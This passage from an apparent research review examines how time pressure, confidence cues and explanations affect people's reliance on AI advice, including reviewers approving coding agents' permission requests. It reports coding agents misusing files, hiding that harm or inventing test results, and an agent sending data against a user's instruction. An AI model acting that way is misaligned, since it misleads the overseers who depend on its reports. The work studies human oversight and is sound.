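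*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) found a clearer advantage for judging before seeing the aid's advice. Participants looked for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure reduced performance about as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced performance only for people who worked alone.

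One possible reason is that having less time to look makes the person's first answer worse but doesn't affect the quality of the advice. Someone who judges first can use the advice to correct a rushed answer, while someone who sees the advice first has to take it in and inspect the bag within the same few seconds. However, the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

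Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so there was room for the kind of gain that Rice and colleagues found.

People differ a great deal in how much they rely on advice, and these differences are fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would overrely more in the second half, with and without timers. They also ran an exploratory analysis of people who received a random mixture of recommendation-first puzzles, judgement-first puzzles and puzzles without AI. On hard puzzles with timers, the half of participants who overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same in either order and were faster when they saw the recommendation first,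 so requiring everyone to answer first would slow these people down without making them more accurate.

### Which part of the decision is rushed

A deadline can shorten either step of a judgement-first decision, the initial look or the final decision. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the time for each step separately. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the initial look depended on the task. Participants generally stayed with their first answers.

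The accumulation model accounts for this if the head start goes to the person's own answer instead of the recommendation. Suppose a reviewer has already reached a different conclusion and so starts 0.25 closer to "reject". Time pressure would reduce how often the reviewer accepts right recommendations from 79% to 46%, and slightly increase how often they accept wrong ones, from 6% to 10%. It would then mainly cause under-reliance, the opposite of its effect on someone who saw the recommendation first.

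A short initial look leaves some people with a weak first answer that they readily give up, but it can also leave them with less information for judging the AI's answer. Which effect is stronger may depend on how quickly a person can form an impression in that task.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The pathology experiment described earlier also tested time pressure. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member, all unpaid volunteers. More than half had over 15 years of experience. In each round, one without AI and one with it, they assessed half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test took that long on average. The image blurred three-quarters of the way through the countdown, but participants could still answer after time ran out.

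The table combines results from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Errors are in percentage points, and reliance is measured with the version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
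| Reliance on the AI's prediction | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct first estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts moved further towards the AI's prediction under the countdown, and the change was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) found almost the same increase, from 0.48 to 0.54, when they excluded estimates for which the measure of this movement is undefined. In their statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

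Some of this increase could come from less precise estimates. The reliance measure counts any change between the two rounds, even one in the wrong direction, and hurried estimates probably vary more. If the first estimates are noisier, they also predict the final ones less well, so the statistical model may attribute more of the final estimates to the AI. Reliance may still have risen, but both problems could exaggerate the increase.

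However, wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate equally often with and without the countdown. Both results can hold because a first estimate counts as overturned only when the expert crosses the 25% threshold. If the AI's prediction is 15 points from the expert's first estimate, moving 55% of the way instead of 49% changes the answer by less than one percentage point, which is rarely enough to cross the threshold. The counts are also too small to rule out that the countdown raised or lowered the 7% rate by about four percentage points, which would be a considerable change.

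Over the whole experiment, the AI's advice turned 29 wrong first estimates into correct ones and 38 correct ones into wrong ones. By this count it did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error. For a laboratory deciding whether to run a test, having an estimate on the correct side of the threshold matters more than having one a few points closer to the truth.

The weakest part of the evidence is the larger errors under the countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues took as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. Each average comes from only 19 cases with widely varying errors, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A difference of about 8 points could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

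*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It measured how much weight the AI's prediction carried when the expert's first estimate was wrong. The weight was 0.60 when the prediction was within 15 percentage points of that estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident in the first group, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. An AI that makes the same mistake as an expert can therefore make the mistake harder to correct. The weights are rough, though, because it is hard to separate the influence of two estimates that are close together.

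The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this bias but concluded that the countdown had weakened it. For each extra percentage point between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final answer was about 0.65 points further from the AI's prediction without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

A general increase in reliance would produce the same change. An expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI ends up 0.65 points away for every point of initial distance, and one who always moves 44% ends up 0.56 points away, whether or not the AI agrees with them. Rosbach and colleagues compared the weights for nearby and distant predictions because they recognised this problem, but they didn't repeat that comparison with and without the countdown. They suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias when time was short.

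The experts' average confidence with the AI's help hardly changed under the countdown, from 3.65 to 3.63, even though they relied more on a model that was badly wrong on some of the images.

### Cognitive surrender

The studies so far showed every participant a recommendation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint from the Wharton School, participants could decide whether to consult an AI chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while staying in charge of the rest.

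Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains problems like the bat and ball, where the quick answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People consulted it on more than half of the questions.

In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Comparisons with people who had no AI are harder to interpret because people who consult a chatbot may differ from those who don't. The 40-point gap between right and wrong chatbot answers is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned those answers at random. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

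Shaw and Nave expected time pressure in the second experiment to increase reliance by leaving less time for deliberate thought. They report that a correct AI made up for some of the accuracy lost to time pressure, while a faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. This is good evidence that people follow wrong answers whether or not they are hurried, but much weaker evidence that hurrying makes them do so more often, because total accuracy also depends on how well people reason by themselves and how often they consult the AI. People in a hurry might even consult a chatbot less, since typing a question takes time.

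The accuracy pattern can't show how people came to accept the answers either. A person who read the chatbot's argument carefully and found it convincing would make the same mistake as one who copied the answer without reading the argument, but only the second would have surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense. Some people could be persuaded to think again, since Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people with incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback were far more likely to override wrong answers.

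### Why the experiments disagree

The researchers often measured different things. Rieger and Manzey's main findings are about how well people detected dangerous items, while Swaroop and colleagues counted how often people gave the AI's flawed answer. Hurried people can rely on an AI more and still lose little accuracy, as happened with the alien puzzles. They can also move their judgements further towards an AI's prediction without crossing the threshold used to decide a patient's test, as the pathologists did.

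Whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's recommendation explains another part of the disagreement. The pathologists had given their own answer two weeks before, but the AI's prediction was already on the screen when they saw the image again. In practice this was closer to the recommendation-first order, and their reliance rose under pressure, as it did for Swaroop and colleagues' recommendation-first participants. In Cao and colleagues' study, the people who followed the AI less had just committed to an answer and had little time to reconsider it.

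The order of presentation can't explain why a recommendation shown first protected hurried people in the alien puzzles but not in the luggage task. In the accumulation model, a useful recommendation seen first should reduce the loss from hurrying, as it did in the puzzles. The results may differ because the recommendation saved more checking in the puzzles. There, the AI's explanation named a symptom that led to the recommended medicine, so a participant could check one chain of rules instead of working through all of them. A warning that a bag contains a weapon doesn't make the X-ray quicker to search unless it shows where to look. Tatasciore and Loft have studied whether greater transparency can offset the effects of time pressure for people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

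The effect of reliability was clearest in Rice and colleagues' experiment, where the same increase in dependence helped people with a good aid and hurt them with a poor one. But a reliable aid wasn't enough to produce a gain in the luggage task. The 2013 follow-up suggests that a gain also requires people to be worse than the aid at the particular cases they face, and to have been ignoring it when they had time.

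The kind of deadline probably also matters. The timers in the puzzles and the pathology experiment let people continue after time ran out, so each person could decide how much evidence to give up. A strict limit forces everyone to answer according to whichever way they are leaning when time runs out. In a version of the model with a strict limit and no early answers, a reviewer with a head start of 0.25 accepts a wrong recommendation 23% of the time when the limit is one unit of time, 50% when it is a quarter of a unit and 77% when it is a sixteenth. Without a head start, acceptance stays below 50% however short the limit is. Whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement should therefore matter most under very short strict limits.

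Neither kind of timer is much like time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown for each one. A pathologist with a full tray can spend longer on a difficult case and make up the time on easy ones, but a separate 10-second limit for each image discourages this. Being able to divide time this way helps only if the pathologist recognises which cases are difficult.

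In the puzzles and the pathology experiment, either answer moved the participant on to the next case. A programmer who rejects an agent's command, however, may have to explain what was wrong, wait for another proposal and check that one too, while accepting lets the job continue. A deadline for the whole job therefore gives the programmer a reason to accept that is unrelated to how good the command looks. In the model, this would move the "accept" end of the line closer and leave the "reject" end where it was. Experiments that only limit the time for each decision could therefore understate how much a deadline raises acceptance of an agent's requests. Testing this would require giving programmers the same mixture of harmless and planted harmful commands under different deadlines, and varying how much work a rejection causes.

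## What do reviewers rely on when they cannot see the system's reasoning?

Reviewers often have to decide without knowing why the system proposed an action. This happens in four kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example | What the reviewer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives no reasons | An image model displays "40% tumour cells" and nothing else | The features behind the estimate |
| The system gives only a summary | A prompt describes a command as "Run the test suite" | The details that the summary leaves out |
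| The reasons are too long or technical to read in time | An agent's log lists hundreds of steps | Time, expertise or a shorter account |
| The action itself is opaque | `python3 setup.py` runs a file that the reviewer hasn't opened | Knowledge of what the file will do |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a request too technical to read quickly. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user answered "yes, and don't ask again for `sed -i`". That command edits files in place, so the answer could also cover later edits to other files.

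A better explanation can help when reasons are missing, abbreviated or hard to read, but it helps much less when the action itself is opaque. For example, an agent can truthfully say it is running `setup.py` to install the project even if neither it nor the reviewer has opened the file.

Without usable reasons, reviewers rely on other signs that a recommendation is sound. They may consider whether it matches their own answer, how confident it sounds, how well it is written, how well the system has done before, and whether the request looks like earlier ones.

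### Agreement with the reviewer's own answer

Agreement is good evidence that an answer is right when the person and the AI make independent errors. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. They agree in 62 cases out of 100 and are right in 56 of those, or 90%. Agreement is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 of the AI's errors fall among the person's 30, they agree in 90 cases and are right in 70 of those, or 78%, which is slightly below the AI's overall accuracy of 80%.

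People don't seem to allow for this. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers in the US to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. A simulated model was right on 14 of these in every group but agreed with most people's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Nobody found out which answers were correct.

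In the next ten cases, which people found harder, every group saw the same recommendations. Participants who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

The model that always agreed was arguably less useful than the one that agreed only 40% of the time. In six of the first 20 cases, the answer most people confidently gave was wrong. The first model made the same six mistakes, while the second was right in all six.

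### How confident the system sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and researchers can use these to calculate its confidence in an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with how likely the model's wording made its answers seem to be right. They asked 122 people in the US to read ordinary explanations from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

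The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about likely errors, but very little of it reached the readers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the readers.

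Another 179 people read explanations worded to express that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The surer the wording, the more confident they were. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. This may matter less for a permission prompt, since a reviewer can reject a command without knowing what to run instead.

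Confident wording helps reviewers only if the model uses it more often when its answer is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice questions and give a confidence level (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025). The table gives the results for English.

| Model | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among strongly worded answers |
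|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, larger version | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | 41% | 38% |

Strong wording was some evidence that an answer from GPT-4o was right, but almost no evidence that an answer from the Llama models was. Across five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Newer models may express doubt differently.

Rathi and colleagues also tested how bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese responded to such wording, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, and even more often on plain replies that expressed no degree of confidence. Hiding the answer probably made the wording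 more influential than usual. Still, a permission prompt usually resembles the plain reply, so reviewers may take the lack of stated doubt as a good sign.

The certainty an AI displays can affect people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice does. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that confidence averaged 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. It averaged 5.8 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong.

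### Fluent and detailed wording

A person usually needs some knowledge to write a clear, detailed answer. Language models write fluently about things they get wrong, so good writing is weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from them. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The length of an answer can still be a clue to how good the model that wrote it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the length of legal answers with an automatic score for correctness. Models that wrote longer answers on average tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.78). Across 11,055 individual answers, the correlation was only 0.21, and part of that probably reflects differences between models. A reviewer who always works with the same agent would therefore learn very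 little from the length of one answer.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals, from fields including finance and healthcare, to judge 15 answers to reasoning questions. GPT-5 wrote the answers in August 2025. In seven of them, the researchers changed the final conclusion but left the preceding argument intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the d′ values are calculated from them.

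| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

Participants did no better than chance with short answers. It is much less certain that they did best with medium-length ones. The catch rate for medium answers could plausibly be between 36% and 71%, and the seven wrong answers were divided among three length groups, so one or two easy questions could have produced that result.

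On hard questions, a wrong answer can seem more plausible than the right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a language model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones, about 53 seconds compared with 63. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, and they caution that the result probably doesn't generalise. But a reviewer may well face the same problem when an agent's mistake matches a common misconception.

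According to a short review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the cited material only weakly supports the answer.

### The system's record

A good record is a sensible reason to accept recommendations more readily, and people use the record when they know it. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their later reliance on the model depended on this figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them.

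However, an agent's overall record doesn't help a reviewer tell which of its requests are harmful. In signal detection terms, the record shifts the reviewer's criterion (how readily they approve) but leaves d′ unchanged. It can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose an agent has made 950 routine requests, one of them harmful, and 50 requests to change a database's structure, ten of them harmful. Only 1.1% of all its requests were harmful, but 20% of its requests to change the database were.

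He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that a model can perform quite differently on data unlike the data it was tested on, which makes its published accuracy figure unreliable.

The track record a reviewer remembers may also be incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Where the report made clear whether the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people seldom report what they haven't noticed. The agents were also unreliable at reporting the harm themselves. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false claims, such as presenting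 invented test results.

### A familiar command that runs an unseen script

Resemblance to earlier requests is a good guide only when the same text always has the same effect, which wasn't true in the earlier `git push` example. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment as evidence that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when they look like familiar boilerplate. Habituation can add to this effect, but a fully attentive reviewer can also be misled.

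Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. Many Python projects have used a `setup.py` file for installation, so a programmer may have approved the same command dozens of times. Like `npm test`, it runs code that the prompt doesn't show. To judge the request, the programmer would have to read the file and any other files it loads.

Reading the project's own files doesn't always reveal what a command will do. `cargo build`, which turns Rust code into a working program, can also run scripts from packages written by strangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a malicious package whose script reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, and afterwards neither the user nor the agent knows what the script did.

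User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those and uninformative prompts to 31, so at least six involved both. These figures don't show how often prompts are uninformative in general, because people publish reports about failures, not about the many requests that caused no trouble. The 290 also include 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

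Automatic approval came up more than twice as often as uninformative prompts, but the two problems are connected because people have less reason to keep answering prompts that contain little information. Clearer prompts would not help users who have already turned prompts off.

### Actions that depend on earlier steps

Reviewers cannot judge some requests in isolation, even when they can read them in full. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the agent had already copied the raw invoice rows into that file, so sending it would break the user's instruction.

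All the signs a reviewer usually relies on favour approval here. The user would also have sent the auditor a report, the wording is clear, and earlier messages to the auditor may have been harmless.

Hossain and colleagues tested such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests were unsafe. Some unsafe requests broke the rules in ways visible in their details, while others could be recognised only from earlier steps.

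| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, compared with 32.5% when they saw the original instruction and the full log.

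Part of this improvement came from people being more willing to reject requests. Those who saw the full log were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones than those who saw only the short description (d′ of about 1.6, versus 1.3), but they also rejected more harmless requests. If those who saw only the description had rejected harmless requests as often, they would have caught about 54% of the unsafe ones. By this estimate, roughly 9 of the 22 points gained came from stricter reviewing and 13 from better discrimination.

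People who had all the facts in the log still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves which earlier steps mattered. A statement of the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped, but the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals compared with the log, about 8 percentage points, could be due to chance. When the problem ran through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

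Reading the log also added 22 seconds per request, so a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 37 more minutes on them. Under a tight deadline, a complete log may therefore be little more useful than no log. In real work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe, people would probably read the log less carefully than these volunteers did.

### What recognition can check

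Klein's fire commanders recognised situations from cues they could see, and they noticed when events didn't fit. A reviewer who sees only an AI's output can similarly check whether it looks typical for the case, but not whether the system reached it for a sound reason. Extending Klein's recognition model to AI review suggests that hiding the reasoning should do little harm in familiar cases and more in unfamiliar ones.

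*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) partly tests this prediction. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers in the US estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example. A few apartments had an odd layout, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced these.

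For ordinary apartments, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model, as the inference predicts. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, which is the opposite of the prediction. The second experiment, with 750 new participants, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. That would explain why the difference later disappeared when participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and again when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Recognition seems to have worked best when people paid attention to the case.

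The experiments only partly apply to agents. The researchers did not select participants for their knowledge of property, and a price formula is much simpler than an agent's reasons for an action. Participants could also see how many bathrooms each apartment had, whereas the prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether or not the script is harmless. Researchers don't appear to have made the same comparison with permission prompts.

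## Does showing the reasoning lead to better approvals?

When a reviewer can't see why a system proposed something, the system can display its reasons. If bad recommendations come with bad reasons, the reviewer can spot the flaw and reject them. But reasons can also make any recommendation more persuasive, including a wrong one. In signal detection terms, explanations may raise d′, or they may only shift the criterion towards accepting.

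### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained its recommendations than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

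The researchers therefore used AI models about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers in the US, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, so a wrong recommendation came with an argument as polished as a right one.

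On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

The overall figure combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped in both cases, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a gain of one percentage point on those 42 is enough to cancel a loss of five points on the other eight.

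The confidence score was also hard to improve on. The AI was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, and on one of the 25 where it was more confident. Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so disagreeing helped only if people could tell which seven were wrong.

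In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a badly overpriced apartment. The experiments also tested whether people understood the model. Participants who saw a formula with two features predicted the model's output best, ahead of those who saw one with eight. But on an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw either formula made larger errors than people who saw only the prediction, and people with no model made the smallest errors. Understanding how a model works evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes.

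### What it costs to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to check.

They tested this account in five experiments with 731 online participants in the US. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

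The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. In another experiment, the researchers spelled the path out in words ("left, up, right"). Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from when there was no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, as expected under this account.

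An example with invented times shows why the size of the maze and the form of the explanation both matter. Suppose solving a maze takes *s* seconds, tracing the AI's path takes *v* seconds, and the AI is wrong a fraction *e* of the time. A person who checks first has to solve the maze only when the path fails, so the average time is *v* + *e*·*s*. Checking first is quicker than ignoring the AI when

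v < (1 − e) · s

A person who accepts every answer spends no time but gets one maze in five wrong. The last two columns divide the time spent by the number of mistakes avoided, assuming that people who check or solve a maze always get it right.

| | Time to solve | Time to check the path | Solving: seconds per mistake avoided | Checking first: seconds per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | 120 s | 10 s | 600 | 170 |
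| Large maze, path in words | 120 s | 110 s | 600 | 670 |
| Small maze, highlighted path | 6 s | 4 s | 30 | 26 |

In the large maze, the highlight cuts the time needed to avoid a mistake from ten minutes to under three. In the small maze, it saves four seconds, which is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but that is a very small group. The display also has a practical drawback, because software can colour the path only if it has already detected the crossing, in which case it could reject the answer without asking anybody. More importantly, every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visibly broken path. The results therefore show how people respond to explanations that expose the AI's mistakes, which a real system's explanations may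 not do.

### Reasons that a reviewer can only believe

Suppose an image model labels a skin lesion malignant and highlights its irregular border. A doctor can confirm within seconds that the border is irregular. But some harmless lesions have irregular borders too, and only a biopsy would show whether this one is malignant.

Suppose the model is right in 80% of the cases it calls malignant, and the highlighted area looks convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. A convincing highlight then raises the chance that the model is right from 80% to only 82%. An unconvincing one lowers it to 67%, so a doctor who rejected the diagnosis for that reason would usually be wrong. In the maze, by contrast, an unbroken path proves that the answer is right.

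*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference explains most of the conflicting results on explanations. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer. If an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the reader still has to finish the review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

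Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five results with verifiable explanations. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

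They argue that even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers with little effort. They imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly but always lets people see whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with it, by accepting its correct answers and classifying the remaining images themselves.

Verifying one claim may not answer the reviewer's question, though. Fok and Weld change the maze task so that people must find the nearest of three exits. A highlighted path to one exit proves that exit is reachable, but the person still has to trace paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

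Many permission prompts have the same problem. An agent may explain that a command deletes temporary files to free up disk space, and the programmer can confirm that the files are in a temporary folder. But whether the command is safe depends on whether any running program still needs them.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Bansal and Vasconcelos ran their experiments before AI systems commonly showed long passages of reasoning. Current language models often write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it.

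The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the older results. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems with an AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning shown first, or with a summary of that reasoning beside it. People who saw the summary did about as well as people who saw only the answer. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model wrote analyses to accompany predictions about income and reoffending. The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or under-reliance. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, since no analysis can prove that someone will reoffend.

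In other studies, explanations did change what people accepted. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that explanations made people rely more on ChatGPT's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers against a document: passages retrieved from the document and explanations written by a language model. Both made checking quicker without reducing accuracy. But compared with having the document alone, people accepted more answers when given explanations and fewer when given passages.

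Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to stop using what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) varied how much of an AI's reasoning people saw when they had relevant knowledge of their own, and found that revealing the reasoning increased their trust but made them use less of that knowledge. That would be a serious problem for approvals, because a reviewer's main advantage over an agent is often knowing something the agent doesn't, such as which database holds live customer records.

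Whether people notice a flaw in the reasoning depends on the kind of flaw. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one scenario with a picture, an AI's judgement of whether the scenario was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning and checked that the rest had none. The d′ values are calculated from their figures.

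| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | d′ | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 3.2 |
| A crucial step or detail left out | 39.4% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

People could see a contradiction on the page and check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice an omission they had to think of the missing point themselves. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six real models. The participants probably did better than most reviewers would, because they were told to consider whether there was an error.

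Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39%, which would lower a detection rate of 50% to 38%. It had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the AI or trusted it, so their trust ratings did not reveal that they had become less critical. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the AI's judgement reported fewer errors, and suggest that agreement makes people examine the reasoning less. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may instead have led them to disagree.

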